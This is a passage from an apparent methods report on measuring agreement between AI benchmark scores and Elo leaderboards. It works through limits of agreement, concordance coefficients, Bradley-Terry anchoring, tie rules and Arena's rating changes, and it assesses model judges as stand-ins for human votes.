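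Converted scores would not be interchangeable either, unless the errors were small. Ho and colleagues report an average R², the share of variance the predictions explain, of 0.81 for benchmarks with more than 40 scores and 0.71 for those with more than 25. If a benchmark's scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, an R² of 0.81 leaves errors with a standard deviation of 8.7 points, so the predictions for 95% of models would fall within about 17 points of their actual scores. That is good enough for studying progress over several years, but much too imprecise for a tolerance of 5 points.

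Some of the prediction errors vary by developer. On SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which uses images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. A single capability number can't represent both strengths, so a conversion from GeoBench to SWE-bench would tend to favour Gemini models. This is the failure of population invariance that Dorans and Holland described.

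The conversion is also unreliable for scores near the floor or ceiling. On a benchmark with a slope of 2, a 1-point error in the score changes the estimated capability by 0.02 at a score of 50%, but by about 0.1 at 95%. Ho and colleagues suspect that they overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks because few models had scored well on them.

### OlympiadBench and OmniMath

In *Benchmark²*, Qian, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran 11 models on 15 benchmarks to assess the benchmarks' quality. Kendall's tau between two tests of advanced mathematics, OlympiadBench and OmniMath, was 0.99. No pair of models changed order between the two tests, and tau was below 1 only because two models tied at 61.8 on OlympiadBench but differed by 0.9 points on OmniMath.

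Qian and colleagues published the scores but did not test absolute agreement. The statistics below are new calculations from their table.

| Model | OlympiadBench | OmniMath | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 6.8 | 6.7 | 0.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 49.4 | 34.8 | 14.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 61.8 | 56.2 | 5.6 |
| Llama-3.1-Instruct-8B | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
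| Llama-3.1-Instruct-70B | 18.3 | 13.9 | 4.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Instruct-1.5B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Instruct-7B | 8.1 | 10.4 | −2.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Instruct-72B | 52.2 | 44.1 | 8.1 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 28.9 | 22.9 | 6.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 61.8 | 57.1 | 4.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 64.8 | 62.0 | 2.8 |

The bias is 4.05 points and the standard deviation of the differences is 4.70, so the limits of agreement are −5.2 and 13.3. The CCC is 0.969 with the divisor n, and ICC(2,1) is 0.971. This agreement is "substantial" on McBride's scale and "excellent" on Koo and Li's. But the interval for the upper limit runs from about 10 to 21, so a laboratory with a tolerance of 5 should reject the replacement. With a pass mark of 45, two models would pass on OlympiadBench and fail on OmniMath.

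The coefficients are high because the models' scores range from 0 to 65. Four of the 11 models scored below 11 on both tests, which leaves little room for a lower score on OmniMath. Without those four, the bias rises to 6.6 points. The intervals are probably too narrow, because nine of the 11 models are versions of Qwen or build on it.

Converting scores does not help much. Subtracting the bias leaves a prediction interval of ±10.9 points for a new model, and a regression line narrows it only to ±10.2 in the middle of the scale. A line fitted to the other ten models would underpredict the 7B DeepSeek model's OlympiadBench score by 11 points. The average difference varies by family, from 1.9 points for Qwen2.5 to 6.8 for DeepSeek, but with only three models per family this could be chance.

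Another comparison in *Benchmark²* shows a conversion that works much better, up to a point. Qian and colleagues shortened their benchmarks to about 35% of the questions, keeping those that best separated strong models from weak ones. For the average of the five mathematics tests, tau between the short and full versions was 0.96. The scores themselves moved a long way. Qwen3-32B rose from 63.5 on the full version to 97.1 on the short one, while Llama-3.1-Instruct-8B fell from 13.3 to 4.2. A constant correction would leave a prediction interval of ±34 points, but a line fitted to the 11 models reduces it to about ±6:

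full score = 10.9 + 0.544 × short score

Qian and colleagues also tested three Qwen2.5 base models that they had not used to select the questions, which allows a small independent check of the line. Its predictions for the two larger models are within a point of their scores on the full version. The smallest model scored 1.1 on the short version, from which the line predicts 11.4 on the full version, but it scored 1.5.

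## Why Elo ratings have no fixed zero, and what that does to the three statistics

A score of 0% means that a model answered nothing correctly, and the comparisons so far have relied on both benchmarks sharing that zero. Many leaderboards instead rate models from head-to-head contests, in which a person or another model picks the better of two answers. The resulting Elo ratings have an arbitrary zero, so the bias between two Elo leaderboards may reflect only where each publisher put it.

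### From votes to ratings

The Bradley-Terry model gives each competitor a strength, θ, and derives the chance of winning from the difference between two strengths:

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ_i − θ_j)))

Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots*, trace the model to Zermelo in 1929, before Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952. Software searches for the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable. Multiplying each strength by 400/ln 10, or about 173.7, gives an Elo rating, R, on a scale where a gap of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1:

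P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(R_i − R_j)/400))

| Gap in Elo points | Chance that the higher-rated model wins |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 50 | 57% |
| 100 | 64% |
| 200 | 76% |
| 400 | 91% |

### Why the zero is a convention

Suppose a publisher adds a constant c to every rating. For any two models, the gap becomes

(R_i + c) − (R_j + c) = R_i − R_j

so the predicted chance of winning stays the same. The probability of the whole set of votes depends only on these chances, so it stays the same too. No number of votes can favour one value of c over another.

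The publisher has to choose a zero, and this choice is called the anchor. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) makes the strengths add up to zero. According to Ameli and colleagues, the developers of Chatbot Arena fixed the score of one model instead.

A laboratory therefore can't rely on a fixed pass mark such as 1400. The publisher could add 100 points to every rating, and models would pass without having improved. A safer rule is that a new model must have at least a 60% chance of beating a named rival, because that chance depends only on the gap between the two models' ratings.

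### Gemini 2.5 Pro at 1124 and 1451

The company behind Chatbot Arena, formerly LMArena and now Arena, has released its rating software. The worked example in LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, which announced the release, prints a rating of 1124 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. In October 2025, the text leaderboard on LMArena's *Leaderboard Overview* showed 1451 for the same model. Two other models appear both in the printed example and in the leaderboard's top ten:

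| Model | Software example | Public leaderboard | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1124 | 1451 | 327 |
| o3 | 1079 | 1439 | 360 |
| ChatGPT-4o, March 2025 version | 1078 | 1440 | 362 |

A different anchor alone would put the same number in all three rows of the last column. The numbers vary because the example fits the basic Bradley-Terry model to votes released in July 2025, whereas the public leaderboard had later votes and used an extended model that adjusts for the style of the answers. Gemini leads o3 by 45 points in the example, which means a 56% chance of winning, but by only 12 points on the leaderboard, which means a chance of just under 52%. That 33-point change is a real disagreement between the two sets of ratings. Adding a constant to one set would remove most of the remaining difference.

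A model can have a higher rating on the leaderboard where it ranks lower. On the same day, Gemini 2.5 Pro was rated 1402 for web development, where it shared fourth place, and 1241 for tasks with images, where it shared first.

A rating can also drift on a single leaderboard. Google reported 1470 points for text and 1443 for web development when it announced the preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro that was due to become the stable release. By October the ratings had fallen to 1451 and 1402, but the model had not necessarily become worse.

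### What an offset does to each statistic

Take two identical sets of invented ratings, each with a standard deviation of 50, and add c points to every rating in one of them. The correlation is still 1, and both limits of agreement equal the offset because there is no scatter. For the CCC, the formula gives

CCC = 2 × 2500 / (2500 + 2500 + c²)

With no scatter, ICC(2,1) has the same value.

| Offset c | r | ICC(3,1) | CCC and ICC(2,1) |
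|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 20 | 1 | 1 | 0.93 |
| 50 | 1 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 1 | 1 | 0.33 |
| 300 | 1 | 1 | 0.05 |

The two leaderboards in every row give exactly the same predictions. An offset of 20 or 300 Elo points doesn't affect how the models compare with one another, whereas an offset of 20 percentage points would be a serious disagreement and one of 300 would be impossible.

The same thing happens with real leaderboards. In 2026, nine models had ratings on both Arena's overall text leaderboard and one of its category leaderboards. Their category ratings were higher by 22 to 51 points, and by 39 on average. For these ratings, r is 0.992, the CCC is 0.81 (with the divisor n) and ICC(2,1) is 0.83. Subtracting 39 from every category rating raises the CCC to 0.99, moving it from "poor" to "substantial" agreement on McBride's scale.

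As with percentages, the CCC depends on how widely the models' ratings are spread. On the overall leaderboard, Granite 4.1 8B is 131 points below the next-lowest of the nine models. Without it, the CCC falls to 0.48, although r is still 0.96.

Part of the 39 points could be real, because these nine models might be better at that category, relative to the rest of the leaderboard, than they are at text in general. An analyst can't tell this apart from a change of anchor using the nine models' ratings alone, and would also need the ratings of the other models.

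### Centred ratings have no bias to measure

One remedy is to centre each leaderboard's ratings by subtracting the mean rating of the shared models. Both means are then zero, so the bias is zero by construction and there is no point in testing it.

Centring also removes most of the difference between the coefficients. Without the bias term, the CCC becomes

CCC = 2s_ab / (s_a² + s_b²)

which is also the formula for ICC(3,1). ICC(2,1) comes out slightly higher, because its denominator still subtracts an allowance for chance error in a bias that centring has already removed. For the nine Arena models, the centred CCC and ICC(3,1) are both 0.989, while ICC(2,1) is 0.990. An analyst who reports ICC(2,1) for centred ratings as evidence of absolute agreement has measured little more than consistency.

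In the invented ten-model example, the bias makes up about nine tenths of the mean squared difference. The laboratory was right to count it, because A and B both report percentages of correct answers. If they were Elo leaderboards, all of that bias could come from the choice of anchors.

### Fixing the zero with one model

The other common method gives one model, the anchor, the same fixed rating on both leaderboards, such as 1000. The bias is then no longer zero by construction, but it includes the error in the anchor's results. If the anchor was lucky on A, its rating there can't rise, so every other model's rating falls instead.

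Suppose two leaderboards would agree perfectly except for chance error in the anchor model's results, with a standard error of 20 points on each. Together, the two errors would shift every other model's difference by the same amount, with a standard error of √(20² + 20²), or about 28 points. If the ratings have a standard deviation of 50, a 28-point shift would lower the CCC of the other models from 1 to 0.86. The usual standard error of the bias would not account for this shift, because it is calculated from the scatter of the differences, and a shift that all the models share adds no scatter.

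Wu, Junker and Niezink (2022), in *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models*, show how much a poorly chosen anchor can widen confidence intervals. In March 2020, 52 people in a university statistics department voted between pairs of online activities. The software fixed the score of the first of the 21 activities in the file, "Virtual Meeting", at zero, although it had appeared in only 8 of the 750 comparisons. This left "Virtual Meeting" with no apparent error and made the confidence intervals of all the other activities very wide. When Wu and colleagues made the scores add up to zero instead, most intervals shrank and "Virtual Meeting" had the wide one. They prove that this second anchor gives the smallest total variance across the scores, and recommend it. The gaps between activities are the same with either anchor, so the extra uncertainty matters only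 to someone who reads each score by itself.

### Why the spread differs too

Two leaderboards can also show different gaps between the same models. Bradley-Terry strengths measure the gap between two models relative to the randomness of the results, so more random results bring the ratings closer together.

For example, a gap of 200 points gives the stronger model a 76% chance of winning. If a fifth of the voters choose at random, the stronger model wins 0.8 × 76% + 10% = 71% of the votes, and the gap estimated from those votes is only 154 points. A gap of 400 points shrinks to 272, so random voting shrinks large gaps proportionally more than small ones.

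Easy prompts have a similar effect. If both models answer well, voters have little reason to prefer either, and the stronger model's share of the votes falls towards half.

Contests with clear outcomes can produce much wider gaps. *ArtifactArena* (Tiwary, Mayo and colleagues, 2026) had models design robots that fought in a physics simulator, where a robot could win by pushing its opponent off a raised ring. The top three models had ratings of 1539, 1310 and 1223. On LMArena's text leaderboard in October 2025, the top ten lay within 17 points. The models and tasks were different, so random voting may not be the main reason for the narrower spread, but a 17-point lead is hard to interpret without knowing how widely ratings typically vary.

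Two publishers could also get different rating gaps from the same votes by treating ties differently. Of the 1.37 million Chatbot Arena comparisons that Ameli and colleagues analysed, 20.4% were ties. The original Bradley-Terry model doesn't allow for ties, so an analyst can drop them or count each as half a win for each side. Suppose one model wins 50 contests against another, loses 30 and ties 20. Dropping the ties gives odds of 50 to 30, a gap of 89 points. Counting them as half-wins gives odds of 60 to 40, a gap of 70 points. Ameli and colleagues found that more elaborate models, which give ties their own probability, fitted the data better.

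The mix of prompts and the share of ties can change within one leaderboard. In May 2026, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), the company began counting votes from ordinary chat sessions that it had turned into contests between two answers. These sessions have harder prompts, and their counted votes include no ties. Both features would tend to widen the gaps between ratings, though Arena said only that scores might shift slightly.

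Regularisation is a penalty on ratings far from zero. It stops a model that has won all of its few contests from getting an infinite rating, but it also compresses the scale. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, used a light penalty when recalculating ratings to estimate uncertainty. A model that had beaten the anchor model in nine of ten contests would be rated 382 points above it without a penalty and 378 with theirs. A penalty 100 times as strong would reduce the gap to 216. With 900 wins in 1,000 contests, even the stronger penalty would reduce the gap by only 4 points, so regularisation mainly affects models with few results.

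### Half the spread

Suppose that centred ratings have a standard deviation of 50 on leaderboard A and 25 on leaderboard B, with r = 1. Every gap on B is then half as large as on A, and

CCC = 2 × 50 × 25 / (50² + 25²) = 0.8

Unlike an offset, this disagreement changes the predicted win rates. Two models that are 100 points apart on A are 50 apart on B, so the stronger one is expected to win 64% of contests according to A and 57% according to B. Changing the anchor can't reconcile these predictions or raise the CCC above 0.8. Standardizing both sets of ratings would raise it to 1, but only by hiding the difference, as it does with percentages.

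The cause could still be a technical choice, such as how ties are treated, rather than the voters' judgement. An analyst with the original votes should first recalculate both sets of ratings with the same tie rule and penalty. If the spreads still differ, the voters or the prompts on B probably separate the models less clearly.

As with percentages, a smaller difference in spread barely lowers the CCC. If B's gaps were 10% smaller than A's, the CCC would still be 0.994.

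### Elo against percent correct

Some developers report both kinds of score for the same benchmark. In *DiagnosticIQ*, De Silva, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested 29 language models on choosing repairs for industrial equipment such as boilers and chillers. To get Elo ratings, they compared every pair of models on each question. A model won if it was right and the other was wrong; otherwise, they dropped the comparison. They used the resulting 633,252 wins and losses to calculate ratings with a mean of 1500.

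The ratings had a Pearson correlation of 0.993 with accuracy and a Spearman correlation of 0.997, which De Silva and colleagues describe as strong agreement. This report calls that strong association, and it is unsurprising because both scores come from the same answers. Absolute agreement between them is undefined, because subtracting an accuracy from a rating, such as Claude Opus 4.6's 77.4% from its 1727, gives a number with no unit.

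Software will still calculate a CCC, but its value depends on the anchor and gives no information about the models or the benchmark. For the ten models with the highest ratings, the CCC between the two columns is 0.00015. It would have been 0.13 if De Silva and colleagues had chosen an anchor that made the means of the two columns equal.

A high correlation can also hide confusion about which percentage someone has used. De Silva and colleagues say they compared Elo with macro accuracy, the average over 16 types of equipment. But they list Claude Opus 4.6's macro accuracy as 77.4%, which matches its plain accuracy on one kind of question. Its macro accuracy on the main leaderboard is 73.6%. They also rank Llama 3.1 405B 24th by Elo and 18th by macro accuracy. With 29 models, a six-place difference means Spearman's correlation can be at most 0.990, so the reported 0.997 can't come from the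 same two rankings.

Elo and accuracy are closely related but are not the same quantity. We can see why from the simplest item response model, in which the chance of a correct answer depends on the AI model's ability minus the question's difficulty. If exactly one of two AI models answers a question correctly, the odds that it was the first depend only on the difference in their abilities, because the difficulty cancels out. Replacing easy questions with hard ones would therefore lower every AI model's accuracy but, if the item response model held, leave the expected gaps in Elo unchanged. De Silva and colleagues also consider Elo less sensitive than accuracy to the mix of questions.

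### Equal ratings from two judges

Two judges' votes can produce equal ratings, with the same unit and a similar spread, even when the judges disagree on most prompts. Suppose two judges each compare the answers of models X and Y to the same 100 prompts, and each prefers X on 64 of them. Both sets of votes put X 100 points ahead. But if the first judge prefers X on prompts 1 to 64 and the second on prompts 37 to 100, they make the same choice on only 28 prompts.

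In an October 2026 paper about training language models to write stories, Raychev and colleagues used a judge model to choose between pairs of stories, and the writer model learned from those choices. They then rated successive versions of each writer twice, once with the judge that had trained it and once with a larger reference judge. They calculated the two sets of ratings separately and cautioned that equal ratings from two judges do not show that the judges agree about individual stories. On a plot of one set against the other, a point on the diagonal means that the two ratings are equal, but the judges may still have preferred different stories.

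Changes within each set of ratings are still informative, because the anchor cancels out when one rating is subtracted from another. Between steps 320 and 460 of one training run, the writer's rating rose from 1808 to 1972 with its own judge and fell from 803 to 502 with the reference judge. These opposite changes show that the judges disagree, although the 1,005-point gap between the two starting ratings is meaningless. The ratings from the writer's own judge imply that the later version would win 72% of contests against the earlier one, while those from the reference judge imply 15%.

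## How to compare two Elo leaderboards

The Bland-Altman calculation assumes that the models' scores are independent and equally precise, but Elo ratings are neither. A model's rating also depends on which opponents it faced, and publishers sometimes change how they calculate ratings. An analyst who has the votes behind both leaderboards can address most of these problems by recalculating both sets of ratings and comparing the win probabilities they predict.

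### Errors that depend on each other

Software estimates all the ratings on a leaderboard together. If Model 6 gets lucky in its contests with Model 7, its rating rises and Model 7's falls, so their errors are correlated. The sign of the correlation depends on how the publisher anchors the scale. Suppose ten models of similar strength meet each other equally often. If the publisher fixes the mean rating, the errors of any two models have a correlation of −0.11. If the publisher fixes one model's rating instead, the errors of any two others have a correlation of +0.5, because both include the luck in the fixed model's results.

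The error in the gap between two models is the same either way. Its variance is

Var(R_i) + Var(R_j) − 2Cov(R_i, R_j)

Leaderboards usually publish an interval for each rating but not the covariances between ratings. When one model's rating is fixed, an analyst who ignored the covariance between two other models' ratings would overstate the standard error of the gap between them by 41%.

Ratings also differ in precision. Against opponents of equal and known strength, a model with n votes has a standard error of roughly 347/√n Elo points if there are no ties. That is 6 points for 3,000 votes and 20 for 300. LMArena's policy is to test a public model until it has 3,000 votes, or fewer if its interval is already narrow enough to separate it from its neighbours. A model with few votes can have very different ratings on two leaderboards by chance. A single pair of limits of agreement would therefore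 be too wide for models with many votes and too narrow for models with few.

Checking whether two models' intervals overlap is a poor way to judge the gap between their scores. Arena uses this check in its published range of possible ranks, where a model's best possible rank is one more than the number of models whose whole interval lies above its own. For two models with 3,000 votes each, the intervals stop overlapping at a gap of about 25 points, whereas an interval for the gap itself would exclude zero at about 18.

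### Ratings that depend on the opponents

If the Bradley-Terry model fits, an AI model's expected rating is the same whichever opponents it meets. Tang, Wang and Jin (2025), in *Is Elo Rating Reliable?*, tested the fit on eight sets of results, including chess, tennis and about 1.5 million Chatbot Arena contests between 129 language models. They used half of each set to build extra predictors, then checked whether these improved the Bradley-Terry model's fit to the other half. If the Bradley-Terry model were true, the extra predictors would improve the fit no more than chance allows, but they improved it by more than that in all eight sets.

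The first version of the test found no misfit for Chatbot Arena. Tang and colleagues rejected the model (p = 0.001) after switching to predictors that can detect cycles, in which X tends to beat Y, Y to beat Z and Z to beat X. A further test, which allows for matchmaking based on earlier results, also rejected it. But the misfit had little effect on predictions, since more flexible rating systems predicted the votes no better than Elo did.

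Misfit is more harmful when players face different opponents. In one of Tang and colleagues' invented examples, Player 1 is the strongest of five players and Player 5 is the weakest. Player 2 would beat Player 3 in 60% of contests, but they never meet. Player 2 loses to Player 1 99% of the time and beats Player 4 70% of the time. Player 3 meets only Player 5 and wins 99% of the time. Players 4 and 5 are almost even.

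From these results, the Bradley-Terry model puts Player 3 about 640 Elo points above Player 2, which implies that Player 3 has a 98% chance of beating Player 2, when the true chance is 40%. Because Players 4 and 5 are nearly even, the model gives Player 2 about a 71% chance of beating Player 5, when the true chance is 99%. More data would not correct the order. With 10,000 contests, the confidence intervals for Players 2 and 3 were far apart and in the wrong order.

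Matchmaking on Chatbot Arena is much less lopsided, but strong models tend to meet strong opponents. The ratings of the two models in a contest had a correlation of 0.37. Two leaderboards could therefore disagree because of their matchmaking, even if they had the same voters and prompts.

### When the publisher changes the method

In July 2025 Arena strengthened its removal of repeated prompts, which discards about 10% of votes. Later that month it began giving less weight to contests that occur often and more to rare ones, so that models with many votes would not dominate the calculation. This widened the confidence intervals and produced more ties in the ranking. In September it began removing votes from people with statistically unusual voting patterns.

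The chat-session votes that Arena added in May 2026 had two biases. Voters favoured the answer on the left, and they favoured a model from the same company as the one they had already been talking to. For text and three other leaderboards, Arena added a term for each bias to the Bradley-Terry model, so the chance of winning depends on

θ_A − θ_B + position effect + same-company effect

The software estimates the two effects along with the strengths, which keeps the effects out of the ratings to the extent that the added terms describe them correctly. Another leaderboard with the same biases but no correction could give different ratings even if its voters had the same preferences. Arena also planned to gradually add similar votes cast from March to May, so ratings could shift without any new voting.

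A change in how ratings are calculated can affect a single model. In July 2026 Arena recalculated Claude Fable 5's scores on four leaderboards using only votes from 1 July onwards. Anyone comparing published ratings should record the date of each table and check what changed between them.

### The dispute over private testing

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Chatbot Arena's policies favoured a few large developers. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard. They identified 27 unreleased Meta models in Arena contests shortly before the release of Llama 4, and ten from Google over three months. A developer that tests many variants and publishes only the best score benefits from luck as well as quality. Singh and colleagues simulated this gain and reported it as about 100 points with ten variants in one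 passage, but about 50 points with 20 variants in another.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* rejected both the figures and the charge of favouritism, saying that any developer could test as many variants as capacity allowed. The company objected that the simulation drew scores from a normal distribution whose arbitrary spread determined the result. LMArena's own simulation, based on Arena data, gave a boost of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which the company said fades to zero as new votes arrive.

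A rough calculation supports LMArena's claim about how much luck can raise a score. The highest-scoring of 50 equally good variants should score about 2.25 standard errors too high, or 14 points if each variant gets 3,000 votes. Another 3,000 votes for the winner would halve that excess.

The larger disagreement is about real differences between variants. *Feedback on Figure 7*, LMArena's technical note, argues that these are not bias, because benchmarks are partly meant to help find the best model. That is reasonable for one leaderboard but causes a problem when comparing two. A developer who picks the variant that does best on A may be picking one that suits A's voters and prompts in particular. That advantage will persist with new votes on A but may not appear on B.

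Singh and colleagues also submitted models of their own. Two identical copies of one model scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models between them. LMArena replied that the intervals overlapped, and a 17-point gap is within the noise when each score is uncertain by about 20 points. Two different variants of a larger model scored 1097 and 1059, a gap just large enough to suggest a real difference.

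The two sides disagreed less about uneven sampling. The highest share of a day's contests for any one model was 34% for Google or OpenAI, compared with 3.3% for Reka. LMArena said it deliberately showed the best models more often to improve users' experience. If the Bradley-Terry model fits, uneven sampling mainly makes some ratings more precise than others.

Retiring models is more of a problem for ratings because the prompts change over time. The share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. Singh and colleagues simulated four models on a changing mix of two tasks. When one model was removed halfway, the final ranking differed from the ranking when all four stayed. A retired model's rating reflects the prompts used while it was active, so comparing it with a recent rating on another leaderboard mixes the effect of the date with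 the effect of the leaderboard.

### The procedure

1. Keep the models that appear on both leaderboards. Leave out those with a "preliminary" score, Arena's label for a model that it tested anonymously and that has too few votes since release.
2. Refit both sets of votes with the same software, tie rule, penalty, weights and corrections.
3. Subtract the mean rating of the common models from each set.
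4. Calculate each model's A rating minus its B rating, draw the difference plot and find the standard deviation, s.
5. Resample the votes with replacement and repeat steps 2 to 4 several hundred times.
6. Convert the gaps between models into win chances, and compare the changes with the tolerance.

If there are enough votes, the analyst should use only contests between models that appear on both leaderboards, so that both sets of ratings have the same pool of opponents. The contests must also connect all the models. If one group has never played the rest, or has won every contest against them, the votes can't determine the gap between the groups.

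The second step needs votes as well as ratings. LMArena's Arena-Rank package supplies the software, but Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* says the company releases only a fraction of its data. An analyst who has only the published ratings can still align and compare them, but can't tell whether a disagreement comes from the voters or the method.

Refitting matters most when one publisher updates ratings after every contest, as in chess, and the other fits all the votes at once. *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models* (Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil, 2024) points out that ratings fitted to all the votes converge to the true strengths if the statistical model is right, but ratings updated one contest at a time do not. *Ranking Unraveled* (Daynauth, Clarke and colleagues, 2025) also lists inconsistent rankings among the problems of using Elo for language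 models.

Resampling accounts for both correlated errors and unequal vote counts, because each repetition produces a complete new set of ratings. If some people voted many times, the analyst should resample people instead of single votes. The two leaderboards may also share votes, for example when one is an overall ranking and the other is one of its categories. In that case, each draw must include every shared vote the same number of times in both.

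### A tolerance in win chance

A rating gap matters because of the win chance it predicts, so the tolerance should be a change in win chance. Suppose that a laboratory choosing between models would not mind a change of 5 percentage points. Starting from an even match, that is

400 × log₁₀(0.55/0.45) = 35 Elo points

The same 5-point change in win rate corresponds to more Elo when one model is a strong favourite. Moving from 90% to 85% takes 80 Elo points, and moving from 90% to 95% takes 130. A limit of 35 Elo points is therefore safe for every pair of models, though stricter than necessary for uneven ones.

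If we multiply every score in the invented ten-model example by ten and treat the results as Elo ratings, the bias becomes 60 points. Subtracting each leaderboard's mean from its ratings removes this bias. The remaining differences are −20, 20, −10, 10, 0, −30, 30, 0, −20 and 20, with a standard deviation of 20.

A gap involves two models, so its change from A to B has a standard deviation of 20 × √2, or 28 points. The factor √2 is exact for the average squared change over all pairs, even though the errors are correlated, as long as s uses the divisor n − 1. The limits of agreement for gaps are

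±1.96 × 28.3 = ±55 points

If two models are evenly matched under A, either model's chance of winning under B could be anywhere from 42% to 58%. That range goes beyond the tolerance of 5 percentage points, so the leaderboards are not interchangeable for this purpose. The conclusion holds despite the small sample, because even at the lower end of its 95% confidence interval, s would be about 14 and the limits would be ±38, which is still too wide.

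Switching from leaderboard A to B changes the predicted win chance by more than 5 percentage points for six of the 45 pairs of models. The largest change is between Models 6 and 7. Model 7 leads by 50 points on A, which gives it a 57% chance of winning, but trails by 10 on B, which gives it a 49% chance. The gap between Models 1 and 10 changes by 40 points, but Model 10's chance only falls from 93% to 91%.

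The limits for gaps would be within 35 points only if s were below 12.6. Even two leaderboards with no real disagreement would need about 1,500 votes per model on each leaderboard to get s that low. With 3,000 votes per model on each, noise would account for about 80 of the worked example's variance of 400. That leaves real disagreement with a standard deviation of about 18 points, so collecting more votes would not make these leaderboards interchangeable.

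### Estimating human ratings from model judges

*From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (Kargi and Salinas, June 2026) tested whether language-model judges could substitute for Arena's human voters, using public Arena votes on 55 models. Eight judges each scored about 25,000 pairs of answers, rating both answers from 1 to 10 on six criteria. They received each pair in both orders to reduce any preference for the first answer.

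Kargi and Salinas treated each of the 55 models in turn as new. They rated the other 54 from the judge's verdicts, held those ratings fixed, and rated the new model from its contests against them. They then repeated both steps with the human votes, using the same penalty and scale. The penalty also centres the 54 ratings at 1500, which aligns the judge and human scales on the mean of the common models instead of on a single anchor.

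They first counted each verdict as a win, a loss or a tie. The judges ranked the models much as people did, but their ratings were an average of 45.9 points away from the human ones, too high for strong models and too low for weak ones. This proportional bias arose because a narrow preference counted as much as a decisive one, so a judge that nearly always slightly preferred the better model made it look almost unbeatable.

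Kargi and Salinas then replaced each verdict with a win chance. If s is now the difference between the two answers' scores, the chance is

1 / (1 + e^(−βs))

They estimated β from human votes between the other 54 models, which sets the spread of the judge's ratings without using any human votes on the new model. With β = 0.5, a one-point lead counts as a 62% chance of winning and a six-point lead as 95%. The mean absolute error fell to 17.9 points, averaged over the judges. Four of them show how little the rank correlation reveals about the error:

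| Judge | Spearman's rho, using verdicts | Error in Elo, using verdicts | Error in Elo, using win chances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma4-26B-A4B | 0.976 | 55.9 | 15.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.968 | 27.5 | 16.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.943 | 63.4 | 17.1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.868 | 43.9 | 24.5 |

Gemma had the highest rank correlation of the eight judges but also the second-largest error. Switching to win chances changed each judge's rank correlation by at most 0.012, so rank correlations alone would not have shown the improvement.

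An average error of 17.9 points is still large for models that are close together. If the errors are normal and independent, it corresponds to a standard deviation of about 22 points per model and limits of about ±62 points for the gap between two models. When human voters are evenly split between two models, the judge's ratings could imply a win rate anywhere from 41% to 59%. For two models 17 points apart, the distance from first to tenth on the text leaderboard in October 2025, a judge would get the order right about 70% of the time. The gap would have to be about 41 points for the judge to be right 90% of the time. The method can place a new model in roughly the right part of the ranking, but it can't reliably order neighbouring models.

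Some of the error comes from noise in the human votes. When Kargi and Salinas resampled those votes, the average error on a shared set of contests rose from 18.7 to 20.9 points. As with resampled benchmark questions, the increase is an estimate of the noise, which makes up about a quarter of the squared error.

They also used conformal prediction to give each new model a 90% interval. This method divides each known model's error by the standard error of its rating, finds a value that about 90% of these ratios stay below, and uses that value as a multiplier for the new model's standard error. The typical interval was 74 to 143 points wide, depending on the judge. When the multiplier came from the original votes, the intervals contained only 71% of the human ratings in a newer set of Arena votes. Recalculating the multiplier from models in the newer set raised this to 94%.

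Average error alone was misleading on a French-language leaderboard. For one judge, Qwen3.5-27B, switching to win chances cut the error from 82.9 to 47.8 points but lowered rho from 0.845 to 0.660. The judge's score differences only weakly predicted French voters' preferences, so the fitted β was small. This pulled all the ratings towards the middle, which reduced the error but made the models harder to tell apart.

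### A proxy tested by correlation

Ramaswamy, Demeure and Rrapaj (2025), in *Model Consistency as a Cheap yet Predictive Proxy for LLM Elo Scores*, estimate a model's Elo rating from how it behaves as a judge. The model compares answers from pairs of other models. If it prefers the first model in a share p of the contests, the variance for that pair is p(1 − p), and

consistency = 1 − 4 × average variance

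The score is 1 if the judge always picks the same model within each pair, and 0 if it splits its choices evenly. The idea is that stronger models are more consistent judges. No human has to vote on the new model or mark its judgements.

Across 24 models with Arena ratings from 1008 to 1315, consistency correlated with Elo at 0.91. Consistency isn't measured in Elo points, so Ramaswamy and colleagues converted it with a regression line. The converted ratings had a mean absolute error of 35.2 points. They appear to have fitted and tested the line on the same 24 models, which would make the error smaller than it would be for new models. Even so, the error is about twice the average for Kargi and Salinas's judges. If the errors are normal, the limits of agreement for the gap between two models are about ±122 points, so the converted ratings could give a model an expected win rate anywhere from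 33% to 67% against an evenly matched opponent.

The wide range of ratings accounts for much of the high correlation. Within the weakest and middle groups of models, the correlation was 0.74 and 0.76, and among the strongest it was 0.12. Ramaswamy and colleagues acknowledge that the measure can't separate the best models, and suggest using it for smaller models.
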